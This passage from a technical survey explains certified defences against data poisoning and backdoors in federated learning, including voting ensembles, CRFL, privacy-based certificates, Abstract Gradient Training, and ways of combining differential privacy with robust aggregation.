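Voting also lowers accuracy, since each model learns from fewer clients. Using more groups can protect against more malicious clients, but it makes each model worse. For example, ten hospitals could form five groups of two, and a unanimous vote would then be safe from two malicious hospitals. But each model would have learned from only two hospitals, losing much of the benefit of training together.

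Small groups do particularly badly when clients hold different kinds of data. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 clients images of only two of the ten digits, so a random group of five may have no images of sevens. They had the server guess each client's kind of data from a first update and spread clients with each kind across 20 groups. With 50 images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five malicious clients, whereas random groups maintained that level for only up to two. Grouping similar clients together gave an accuracy of only 26.7%, even without an attack.

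The improvement weakens one of the assumptions behind the certificate. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can influence which group it joins by manipulating its first update. That update could also change which honest clients share a group, because the server sorts the clients by analysing all first updates together. The vote counts from an attack-free run would then no longer apply. The certificate seems to hold only for a grouping that is already fixed.

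### Noise on the model's parameters

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one model. After each round except the last, the server clips the model's parameter vector to a maximum norm of ρ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. (Differentially private federated averaging clips each client's update instead.) After the last round, the server clips the model once more and makes 1,000 noisy copies of it, which vote on the prediction for each input.

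The certificate is a radius. No backdoor whose trigger is smaller than this radius can change the label, where the size of a trigger is the Euclidean length of the change it makes to a training record. The proof first limits how far an attack can shift the probability distribution of the noisy models. If R attackers all behave alike,

divergence ≤ 2 · (R · a · L · size of trigger / σ)² · c

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The number a measures each attacker's strength and is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it scales up its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the share of its records it poisons. L limits how much a change in a record can change the gradient. The factor c is at most 1 and shrinks with each honest round after the attack, as clipping and fresh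 noise reduce the difference.

If the top two labels have vote shares p_A and p_B, the winner cannot change as long as the divergence is at most −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²). For shares of 0.7 and 0.1, this limit is 0.316. The radius is the trigger size at which the earlier expression for the divergence equals this limit, so doubling the number of attackers halves the radius.

These formulas assume that all the attackers strike once, in the same round, by training on records with the trigger and then scaling up their updates. The server has to know how many attackers there are, how much they scale their updates and how many records they poison. The loss must be convex and smooth, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie, Chen and colleagues tested only logistic regression. Their value of L also assumes that each record's label stays fixed, although backdoor attackers usually change labels.

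Cao, Zhang and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data without limit, so even one can make a larger change than the certificate covers. They therefore give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against even one malicious client, which seems fair if the attacker may do anything. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest extending the proof to attacks that recur at fixed intervals, but an attacker has no reason to space its attacks evenly.

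The radius can also be tiny. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CRFL against a stronger attack and found that no test input had a certificate for triggers larger than 0.0035. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is smaller than a change of one level, out of the usual 256, in a single pixel. More noise enlarges the radius, but *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that adding enough noise for the radius to cover its trigger greatly reduced accuracy.

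Further honest rounds could in theory make the radius arbitrarily large, but with the default settings of ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01, each round multiplies c by a number indistinguishable from 1, so in practice the radius does not grow.

Robust aggregation helps more because it reduces the attackers' weight in the average. Xie, Chen and colleagues used it to certify much larger radii. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents a later variant and also reports larger radii than CRFL, at similar or better accuracy.

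### A certificate from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one client can change the outcome of training, whether that client is a victim or an attacker. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns a user-level privacy guarantee into a certificate that a prediction survives malicious clients.

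Let F_A be the model's score for its top label on some input, averaged over all the randomness of training, and F_B the average score of the runner-up. Scores lie between 0 and 1. By group privacy, k malicious clients can multiply an average score by at most e^(kε) and add at most δₖ, where

δₖ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The same holds in the other direction. In the worst case, the top label's score therefore falls to e^(−kε)(F_A − δₖ), while the runner-up's rises to e^(kε)F_B + δₖ. The label stays the same if

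e^(−kε)(F_A − δₖ) > e^(kε)F_B + δₖ

Multiplying both sides by e^(kε)(e^ε − 1) and inserting δₖ makes the terms in δ·e^(kε) cancel, which leaves

F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ > e^(2kε) · (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)

Solving for k gives k < K, with

K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

With F_A = 0.9, F_B = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, K is 2.89, so the certificate covers two malicious clients.

The formula counts replacing an honest client with a malicious one as a single change. Some privacy guarantees count only adding or removing a client as a single change, so a replacement takes two changes, which halves the number of malicious clients covered.

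The proof holds for any attack and any kind of model, provided the server clips the updates and adds the noise. But it applies to the average over many training runs, and one run may differ from that average, so a single privately trained model on someone's phone has no such certificate.

### Why more privacy can certify less

If the scores stayed the same, a smaller ε would always give a larger K. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model's predictions less confident. The invented scores below show both effects for δ = 10⁻⁵.

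| ε | F_A | F_B | K | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 |

Each task has a best ε, at which there is neither too little noise nor too much. Xie, Li and colleagues looked for it in three simulations. The first divided handwritten zeros and ones among 200 users, and the second did the same with photographs of airplanes and birds. The third used tweets from 805 people, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. For each ε, the researchers trained 1,000 models to estimate the average scores.

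The certificates covered the most malicious users at an ε of about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for the photographs and 0.22 for the tweets. For the digits, that maximum was about four of the 200 users, with a model that was 97% accurate without an attack. The certificates covered fewer malicious users when users' data differed more, because the model was then less accurate and less confident.

The limit for the digits comes from the value of δ. Xie, Li and colleagues used δ = 0.0029, and with ε = 0.63, even a model with F_A = 1 and F_B = 0 has a K of only 4.5. A smaller δ would raise this limit but would need more noise for the same ε.

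Deployed systems use much larger values of ε than these. The newest Gboard model has an ε of about 4.1. At that value, certifying a prediction against one malicious device would require a top score about 3,600 times the runner-up's.

### The cost in privacy

Estimating the average scores undermines the privacy that the certificate is based on. All 1,000 models use the same private data, so their privacy losses add up to a total ε of about 630 for the digits. Using fewer models reduces the privacy loss but makes the estimates less certain. For the photographs, Xie, Li and colleagues could still certify predictions against up to four malicious users with a total ε of 10.15, but at a confidence level of only 80%.

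With 1,000 models and 99% confidence, the server must subtract 0.048 from its estimate of F_A and add 0.048 to its estimate of F_B. In the example with ε = 0.5, this lowers K from 2.89 to 2.16, which still covers two clients.

Xie, Li and colleagues also derived certificates from record-level privacy, where k counts poisoned records. Each client adds the noise itself, so these certificates allow malicious clients to poison their data but hold only if those clients run the training program correctly. With ε around 0.4 on the digits, the record-level certificates covered about 12 poisoned images. The user-level certificates covered about five malicious users, who together held about 1,250 images.

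### A limit on the attack's success

Even when the attackers can change a label, differential privacy limits how reliably they can do so. Let J be the attackers' expected cost, such as the model's loss on images that carry the trigger when the "correct" answer is the label the attackers want. A low J means a successful attack. If the cost always lies between 0 and some maximum M, then k malicious clients can reduce it from its value J under honest training to no less than

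J′ ≥ e^(−kε) · J − δ · M · (1 − e^(−kε)) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose the attackers' cost is 1 when the trigger fails and 0 when it works, and the trigger would fail 99% of the time after honest training. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, two malicious clients cannot push the failure rate below 36%, so the backdoor works at most 64% of the time. With four clients, that limit rises to 87%. The bound also implies that, when δ is negligible, attackers need at least ln(10)/ε clients to cut their cost to a tenth, which here means five.

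In the experiments, more privacy always improved this bound but did not always improve the certificate for predictions. This is because the bound does not depend on the model confidently favoring the correct label, so a model can resist a trigger and still be inaccurate.

To see how close real attacks come to the bound, Xie, Li and colleagues trained 100 models for each setting and attacked them with triggers, false labels and scaled-up updates. The bound was close to the measured value when there were few attackers, but there was a clear gap when there were many. Scaling updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference because the server clipped them.

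### Choosing a method

| | Voting (FLCert) | CRFL | User-level privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What malicious clients may do | Anything | Train on data with a small trigger and scale up their updates, all in one round | Anything |
| What else the proof assumes | Clients cannot influence the grouping | Known attack strength and a convex, smooth loss | The server clips updates and adds noise correctly |
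| Models trained | 500, each by a small group | 1 | 1,000, each by all users |
| Models run per prediction | 500 | 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 |
| Example | 81% certified accuracy with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious | No certificate for triggers above 0.0035 under a strong attack | About 4 of 200 users covered, in a two-digit task |

The model counts are the ones used in the tests. The example results come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods precisely, but voting looks strongest when there are hundreds of clients and predictions run in a data centre. Differential privacy makes sense mainly for a system that already trains with a small ε. CRFL needs by far the least computation to train, but its certificate depends on choices the attacker makes.

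All of these methods require a trusted server, and none can determine how many clients are malicious. They also replace the usual single model with a vote or an average. Certifying one ordinary model requires bounds on its parameters, which the next section covers.

### Poisoned training and altered inputs together

A backdoor attacker poisons the training and later adds a trigger to an input. The certificates so far compare two models on the same input, so they cover a triggered X-ray only if an honestly trained model would ignore the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) sets a stricter condition. The label must stay the same even if an attacker both changes up to R training records and alters the input by up to a fixed distance.

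Its method adds noise both during training and to the input, then combines the resulting privacy guarantees. It does this with the privacy profile, the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε, because a single pair (ε, δ) is too crude. The profile is the "dual" view of differential privacy, and the "primal" view describes the same guarantee through an attacker's error rates. Existing software can combine the profiles of different kinds of noise.

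If the top label has probability at least p₁ and every other label at most p₂, the top label is safe when

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability the attack can give the top label. The second is 1 minus the highest probability it can give the runner-up.

For Gaussian noise with parameter μ per client, the condition becomes k < (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / 2μ. For the newest Gboard model, where μ is 0.66, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 would be enough to cover two malicious devices added to training. Using the single pair with ε = 4.1 instead would cover none.

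The same formula covers voting among N separately trained models. Picking one of these models at random has δ = R/N at ε = 0, since changing R clients affects at most R models. The condition then requires the winner to lead by more than 2R votes, which is the FLCert rule apart from ties.

The experiments, on digits and small colour photographs, count changed records in one central dataset. They involve no clients or rounds of local training, so they do not cover federated training. The theorem allows units other than records, so a version that counts clients looks possible, but someone would have to calculate the privacy profile for federated training. The method also needs many trained models, and when attackers can add or remove R records, it has to check R + 1 combinations separately.

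That calculation is easy to get wrong. The same work found that an earlier certificate for private training did not account for how the possible shift in the gradients grows with the number of changed records.

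## Bounding every model that altered training data could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which certifies the predictions of one ordinary model instead of a vote or an average over many. At each training step, the method also computes a region containing all the parameters that training could have reached under any permitted change to the data. If every model in the final region gives an X-ray the same label, no permitted change could have altered that label.

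Let T be the training procedure and Θ the final region, so that T(D′) lies in Θ for every permitted dataset D′. Then for any measure J of an attacker's success,

max over permitted D′ of J(T(D′)) ≤ max over w in Θ of J(w)

The left side requires a search over far too many datasets to try. The right side replaces this with a search over parameters, and existing tools can bound a network's output when its weights are uncertain. Θ may contain models that no permitted dataset produces, so the method is sound but not complete.

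### A worked example

A model predicts wx and trains on four records, all with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, so each record's gradient is w − 1. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. An attacker may replace one record with anything. Training truncates every gradient to the range from −2 to 2, because otherwise the replaced record could move w anywhere.

In the first step, the three honest gradients are −1 each and the attacker's is between −2 and 2. The average is between −1.25 and −0.25, so w ends up in [0.025, 0.125].

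In the second step, the honest gradients depend on w and lie between −0.975 and −0.875. Averaging three of these with the attacker's gradient gives a value between −1.231 and −0.156. Interval arithmetic adds the smallest increase to the smallest w and the largest increase to the largest w, so the new bounds on w are [0.0406, 0.2481].

The exact range is [0.0481, 0.2406]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound that is too low because it starts from w = 0.025 but uses the honest gradients for w = 0.125, and no single model has both values. The honest records move w further towards 1 when it starts at 0.025 than when it starts at 0.125, so w cannot end up below 0.0481.

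The gap grows because every step repeats this mistake on a wider range.

| Steps | Exact range of w | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 0.125 | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.0481 to 0.2406 | 0.0406 to 0.2481 |
| 7 | 0.14 to 0.70 | −0.02 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.18 to 0.90 | −0.17 to 1.25 |

In each step, the honest records actually shrink the existing range by 7.5%, and the attacker then adds 0.1 to its width. Interval arithmetic replaces the 7.5% shrinkage with a 7.5% increase. Suppose the model labels a patient "ill" whenever wx is positive. For x = 1, the attacker can never change this label, but interval arithmetic can no longer confirm this after the seventh step.

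### Networks with many parameters

For a neural network, the method computes a range for each neuron's output and then works backwards through the chain rule to get a range for each record's gradient. Suppose an attacker can replace n of the b records in a batch, and training truncates gradients to ±κ. Sosnin and colleagues prove that, for each parameter, the average gradient lies between

(sum of the b − n smallest lower bounds − nκ) / b

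and

(sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b

Training this way typically takes less than twice as long as usual. But it makes the bounds looser, because the formula uses the worst n records for each parameter separately, while a real attacker has to choose one set of records for all parameters. The formula also allows for n replaced records in every batch, but the certificate covers only n records in the whole dataset, since all of them could be in the same batch.

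The guarantee holds for one starting point, one order of the records and one choice of settings. Larger batches make the region tighter because n is then a smaller share of b. More layers make it looser, as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) found in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*. Their paper uses the same regions to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data.

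### Tighter regions at a higher cost

An optimisation program can track the connections that intervals ignore. In mixed-integer programming, each yes-or-no question, such as whether the attacker altered a record or whether a neuron is active, becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. The program can also represent products of unknown weights and activations exactly. A linear relaxation is easier to solve because it replaces each product with linear bounds and lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, so a record can be treated as half altered.

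Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on 128 points in two classes. The model had 10 parameters and trained for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label.

| Method | Total width of the 10 parameter ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation, one step at a time | 311.3 | 66 seconds |
| Linear relaxation, whole training run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
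| Mixed-integer, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer, whole training run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The intervals were 22 times as wide as the exact ranges. Most of the improvement came from analysing the whole run at once with exact yes-or-no choices. Analysing five steps at a time was a poor compromise, taking 15 hours and giving a width of 52.2.

The researchers also retrained the model with each possible flip and found a flip that produced each endpoint of every exact range. With only 128 possible attacks, retraining is simpler than using a solver. A solver becomes useful when an attacker can alter several records or change them by any amount within a limit.

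Even exact ranges for individual parameters lose some information, because the box they form contains combinations that no attack produces. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by encoding training and the test prediction in the same program. The solver then finds the worst attack and proves that none is worse. They achieved this only for small linear models, and the time needed to solve such programs can grow exponentially with their size.

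### Poisoning certificates on real data

For larger problems, Sosnin and colleagues used intervals alone. A label is certified if its lowest score anywhere in the region is above every other label's highest score there.

| Data | Records | What the attacker could influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2 million | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | Useful error bounds even with small changes to every record |
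| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | A linear classifier using 32 features | Weaker certificates than voting, but in seconds |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | The last layer of a small image network | Tolerates nearly 600 false labels per batch of 6,000 |
| Driving video | 31,573 | The final layers of a network that steers a car | Error bounds that loosen quickly as the permitted label changes grow |

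On the digits, the voting method trained 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours. It gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels tested. The main advantages of Abstract Gradient Training are therefore that it is faster and leaves the owner with one model.

For the retinal scans, the researchers first trained a network without images of one disease, then trained its last layer on batches in which half the images showed that disease. With 600 false labels per batch, the certified accuracy fell to that of the original network. Beyond that point, training on the suspect data is not guaranteed to be better than ignoring it. Backdoors were harder to rule out. Even without poisoning, a trigger that changed each input value by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%.

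All these training runs were short, at one to three passes over the data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker have since applied the method to classifiers that use the output of modern language models, but they kept the language models fixed. Bounding the full training of such a model is still far from possible.

### Removing records

Suppose a patient withdraws consent after a hospital has trained a model on their record z. The hospital could retrain without z, but it may prefer a cheaper procedure U that edits the existing model. U provides certified removal if, for every dataset D containing z and every set O of possible models,

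Pr[U(T(D), D, z) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D without z) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The edited model must be nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the record. This resembles differential privacy, and a differentially private model already satisfies it without any editing.

Before any deletion request, Abstract Gradient Training computes a region containing every model that training without up to n records would have produced. If every model in the region predicts the same label for an input, retraining after deleting up to n records would not change that prediction. The regions are tighter than for poisoning because deletion adds no new records. In the worked example, the four records are identical, so removing one changes nothing, and the region after two steps is the single point w = 0.19.

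Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay online after deletion requests as long as it has a certificate for every query. This may be useful while the owner retrains, but it is not certified removal, because the deleted record still affects the parameters and may still affect the confidence score that comes with an unchanged label.

Other methods do meet the formal definition. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* gives such a guarantee without requiring a smooth loss function, so it applies to deep networks. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that the theory is much harder when a model has about as many parameters as there are records.

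### Less noise for private predictions

A company can also train a model without privacy protection, keep it secret and add noise to each answer, which is called private prediction. If a classifier answers 0 or 1, one record can change the answer by at most 1, and noise large enough to hide that change often makes the answer useless. But for most inputs, no single record would change the answer. The company cannot simply use less noise for those inputs, because the amount of noise would then depend on private data and might jump when one record changes.

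Smooth sensitivity prevents such jumps. Let A(k) be the largest change that one record could make to the answer, starting from any dataset that differs from the real one in at most k records. The smooth sensitivity is

SS = max over k of e^(−βk) · A(k)

Changing one record shifts the relevant k by at most one, so it changes SS by a factor of at most e^β. If β is at most ε/6, adding heavy-tailed Cauchy noise with scale 6 · SS/ε gives differential privacy with δ = 0.

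SS is usually too hard to compute, but a poisoning certificate bounds it. If replacing any k records leaves the label unchanged, A is zero at all distances below k, so SS is at most e^(−βk).

When ε = 2 and an input's label is certified against 15 replaced records, the smooth sensitivity (SS) is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and the Cauchy noise flips the answer 1.3% of the time. Standard Laplace noise, scaled for the worst case, would flip it 18% of the time. Without any certificate, the Cauchy noise would flip it 45% of the time, so the method is worse than Laplace noise for inputs near the decision boundary. At this ε, it becomes better than Laplace noise once the certificate covers seven records.

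In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, Sosnin and colleagues kept accuracy close to that of the noiseless model with an ε up to ten times smaller than they would have needed with worst-case noise. But this ε covers only one answer, and the privacy loss grows with each additional answer.

They also write that any upper bound on SS can set the noise, but the bound itself must not jump between neighbouring datasets. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, argue that their bound does not, and extend the method to models that predict numbers. To save computation, they also allow gaps between the values of k for which they compute regions. This seems unsafe because, if the only values below the full dataset size are 10 and 100, changing one record could replace a certificate for 10 records with no certificate, and the noise would jump.

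The same paper uses the regions to train private models. After some steps, its method adds noise to the parameters and continues training from the noisy values. Because those values are already private, the region shrinks to a single point and the looseness accumulated in the bounds disappears. For small ε, this beat standard private training on digit and film-review datasets when both used the same batch size and learning rate. The method is less promising for large models because, with Cauchy noise, β must be at most ε/6 divided by the number of parameters. For 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, even datasets that differ from the training data in 1,000 records count for only 15% less.

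### What a federated version would need

The worked example is close to federated learning. If each of the four records belongs to a different client, and the server truncates each client's change in w to ±0.2, a malicious client has the same influence as the replaced record and the ranges are the same. The server must do the truncation because a malicious client could skip it. Clients that adapt their attacks to the shared model need no extra treatment because the method already assumes an attacker who knows everything and can act in every step.

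Taking several local steps per round loosens the bounds further. If an honest client in the example starts from a range of possible values of w and takes five steps, the true range shrinks to 0.59 times its original width, but interval arithmetic gives a range 1.61 times the original width. The analysis also assumes a fixed order of training, so it would have to fix which clients join each round and allow for malicious clients that drop out or misreport how many records they hold.

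Secrecy may be the hardest part, because the calculation needs gradient bounds for everyone's data. Clients could compute bounds on their own updates and send them to the server. If at most n clients send false bounds, the formula for replaced records still works with clients in place of records, because it uses the most extreme b − n bounds and false ones can only widen the region. But the server would have to see each client's bounds, which reveal information about the data just as updates do. With secure aggregation, it would see only their sums. The calculation can still be valid if every bound stays within the truncation limit, but in the example this doubles the width of the first range, from [0.025, 0.125] to [0, 0.2]. The server would also need proof that the hidden bounds are within the limit.

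Nobody seems to have published a federated version of Abstract Gradient Training as of December 2026. The closest work is probably *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026). In that paper, each client has a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, and sends the server several separate regions of parameters with their probabilities. The server takes one region from each client and checks whether every possible average of models from those regions is safe. The sum of the probabilities of the safe combinations is a lower bound on the chance that the final model is safe. This certifies the averaging step of federated learning, but only for a single round and with honest clients.

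## Guaranteeing privacy and poisoning resistance at once

Robust aggregation protects the shared model from malicious clients, and differential privacy limits what anyone who studies the model can learn about the clients. The two are hard to combine because each makes the other harder to achieve. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the clients trust the server.

### Two sources of conflict

Clients who do not trust the server have to add noise to their updates before sending them, and the server must then look for malicious updates through that noise. If honest updates lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a malicious update of 3 stands out. But once every honest client has added noise with a standard deviation of 5, an update of 3 or even 8 looks ordinary.

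A trusted server can aggregate the updates first and add noise only to the result. The noise must hide the largest change that one honest client could cause, which is far larger for some robust rules than for the mean. Suppose 501 clients send 0 and 500 send 1, so the median is 0. If one client switches from 0 to 1, the median jumps to 1, while the mean moves by only 0.001. The median therefore needs about 1,000 times as much noise to give the same privacy.

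The trimmed mean is much easier to protect. With 1,000 clients, of whom up to 100 may be malicious, it averages the middle 800 values. Changing one client's value by 1 shifts the result by at most 1/800, so the trimmed mean needs only 25% more noise than the ordinary mean.

### Privacy when some clients are malicious

User-level privacy is defined by comparing training on two datasets that differ in one client's data. Malicious clients complicate this comparison because they can react to what they see. For example, they could choose their values so that the median always falls on one victim's value, making that victim's data unusually visible.

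Xiang and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold for every strategy. A strategy B is any rule, possibly random, by which the malicious clients jointly choose their messages. In each round it can use everything the server published in earlier rounds, but it has no other access to the honest clients' data. Let T_B(D) be everything the server publishes during training when the honest clients hold the data D. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for every B, every set O of possible outputs, and all D and D′ that differ in one honest client's data,

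Pr[T_B(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T_B(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The output includes every intermediate model, so the definition covers malicious clients who spy on other clients while poisoning the model. It does not cover someone who intercepts honest clients' messages to the server.

### The least error that both guarantees allow

Xiang and colleagues also proved how much error any algorithm with this kind of privacy must accept. As in the bound for robust aggregation without privacy, n is the number of clients, f the number of malicious ones, and G a limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ. The model has d parameters. For some set of honest clients,

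squared gradient ≥ constant · [ (f/n) · G² + V + (f/n) · V ]

where V = d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (ε² · (n − f)²).

The first term comes from poisoning and remains even without privacy. V comes from privacy, and the last term is added only when a system needs both privacy and poisoning resistance. The table gives the terms as multiples of G², leaving out the constant, for a model with 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

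| Clients | Malicious | Poisoning | Privacy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

With 1,000 clients, increasing the number of malicious clients from 0 to 100 raises the privacy part, including the interaction, by about 36%. Most of the increase comes from having only 900 honest clients left. With ten times as many clients, the privacy part shrinks by a factor of 100, but the poisoning term doesn't change as long as the share of malicious clients stays the same.

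The interaction term seems to matter less than its separate place in the formula suggests. Because f is below n/2, the term can never exceed half of V, so adding it to V gives at most 1.5 times V, a difference that the bound's unspecified constant can absorb. If the server is trusted, the penalty for having both guarantees is therefore roughly the sum of their separate penalties.

To derive the interaction term, Xiang and colleagues divide the clients into three groups. The first group's data pull the model in one direction, the second group's data pull it in the opposite direction, and the third group's data do not pull it at all. Different combinations of these groups have different best models, but no algorithm with user-level privacy can tell the combinations apart.

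The number of records per client does not appear in the bound. In the worst case, all of a client's records are copies of one another, so more records do not help. The theorem covers only ε below 1, which excludes the published Gboard models.

### Reaching the bound with a trusted server

The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues, ByzULDP, uses momentum, a running average over rounds, in two places. One round works as follows:

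1. Each client computes a gradient on a small batch of its data and clips it to a length of at most C.
2. The client sends a running average of its clipped gradients, mᵢ.
3. The server replaces each mᵢ with β · R + (1 − β) · mᵢ, where R is the noisy result of the previous round and β is between 0 and 1.
4. The server takes the trimmed mean of these vectors and adds Gaussian noise. The sum becomes the new R, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction.

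The clients' momentum reduces the noise from small batches, as it does in robust training without privacy. The server's momentum reduces the noise the server must add for privacy in each round. R is already private, so using it again causes no further privacy loss. A client now influences the result only through the part weighted 1 − β, so with β = 0.85, the value in the experiments, the server can add 15% of the noise it would otherwise need.

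The new information in each round also shrinks to 15%, so the benefit comes from averaging. Shifting and scaling all the vectors shifts and scales their trimmed mean in the same way, so R is a running average of noisy trimmed means. Over many rounds, the noise in this average settles at √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times the noise in a single trimmed mean, or 28% for β = 0.85.

ByzULDP's error has the same order as the lower bound only if the loss is strongly convex and the malicious clients are a fixed share of the total. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. The comparison also leaves out the ratio between the loss's greatest and smallest curvature. For neural networks, the privacy term in the proven error is under a square root, which makes the term larger when it is less than one. The proofs also assume that no gradient is ever longer than C,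 so clipping never changes a gradient.

Xiang and colleagues tested neural networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, and each client had data from only two of the ten classes. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and a rule based on clipping gave useful accuracy, and the trimmed mean did better. These were also the only rules tested in which one client's influence falls as the number of clients grows. Turning off the server's momentum lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in the worst cases.

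The server in this design sees every update and has to add the noise correctly. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic in health care and finance, where the server's operator is legally accountable. They leave open how small the error can be when clients do not trust the server.

### When clients add the noise themselves

Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the server, but it makes poisoning easier. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, use randomised response to explain why. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, each telling the truth with probability 55% and lying otherwise, which gives ε = 0.2. The answers contain only a weak signal, which the server has to multiply by ten to estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes.

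This multiplication also amplifies manipulation. If 100 people whose true answer is no pretend that it is yes but randomise as instructed, they raise the estimate by about 1 percentage point. If they skip the randomisation and always report yes, they raise it by 5.5 points.

Cheu and colleagues proved that every local protocol that estimates an average from one message per person has this weakness, not just randomised response. For small ε, malicious clients can do about 1/ε times as much damage by manipulating their messages as by lying about their data. If the protocol estimates how often people use each of d words, the factor grows to about √d/ε. For average gradients, a malicious share on the order of ε is enough to make the estimate useless.

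Cheu and colleagues suggest two remedies. Protected hardware could check that clients randomise correctly, or a cryptographic protocol could simulate a trusted server so that each client adds less noise. One such protocol uses a shuffler, which mixes everyone's messages before the server sees them. But *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) found that shuffling alone is not enough, because a single malicious user gave existing protocols for counts and sums an error of more than 100%. With added defences, the error stayed well below 1% under attack, and was about twice that of the undefended protocols when nobody attacked.

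The problem persists in newer applications of local privacy. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (November 2026) reported that protocols for counting triangles in a network, such as three mutual friends, were still not robust enough with natural defences.

### Noise that cancels between clients

In 2025, Allouah and colleagues proposed CAFCOR, an algorithm that adds less noise than local privacy requires but does not need a trusted server. Before training, every pair of clients agrees on a secret seed. In each round, both clients use the seed to generate the same Gaussian noise, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. Each client also adds some independent noise.

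This resembles the masks in secure aggregation, but those masks make a single update look completely random. CAFCOR's noise is small enough for the server to compare the noisy updates and remove suspicious ones with the covariance filter.

The privacy guarantee depends on the set S of seeds that the server knows. CAFCOR satisfies secret-based local differential privacy for S if, given S, the record of all messages meets the usual (ε, δ) inequality for any two datasets that differ in one client's data. If S is empty, nobody has colluded with the server. If S contains every seed, the server can remove all the shared noise, and the definition becomes ordinary local differential privacy. Allouah and colleagues focus on an intermediate case, in which the malicious clients give the server all their seeds.

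The table shows how much noise is left in the average with 100 clients, where 1 is the standard deviation of the noise that would hide one update on its own. The figures for CAFCOR come from the condition that Allouah and colleagues proved sufficient for privacy, with equal amounts of independent noise and noise per pair.

| Who adds the noise | No malicious clients | 10 malicious clients, all colluding |
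|---|---|---|
| Each client, independently | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Clients, with noise that cancels (CAFCOR) | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| Trusted server, after a trimmed mean | 0.010 | 0.013 |

CAFCOR performs nearly as well as training with a trusted server when no client is malicious. Malicious clients weaken it because they don't have to subtract their half of the shared noise. With ten malicious clients, each honest update keeps ten pieces of uncancelled noise. In general, the squared error from privacy grows with f + 1, where f is the number of malicious clients. An honest client that drops out would leave noise behind in the same way, so the method suits hospitals better than phones, which drop out more often.

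Privacy noise affects all d parameters equally, so its total spread is much larger than its spread in any one direction. The error guarantee of the covariance filter depends only on the spread in the direction where it is largest, while that of the trimmed mean depends on the total spread. Replacing the covariance filter with a trimmed mean makes the proven bound on the error from privacy noise about n times as large.

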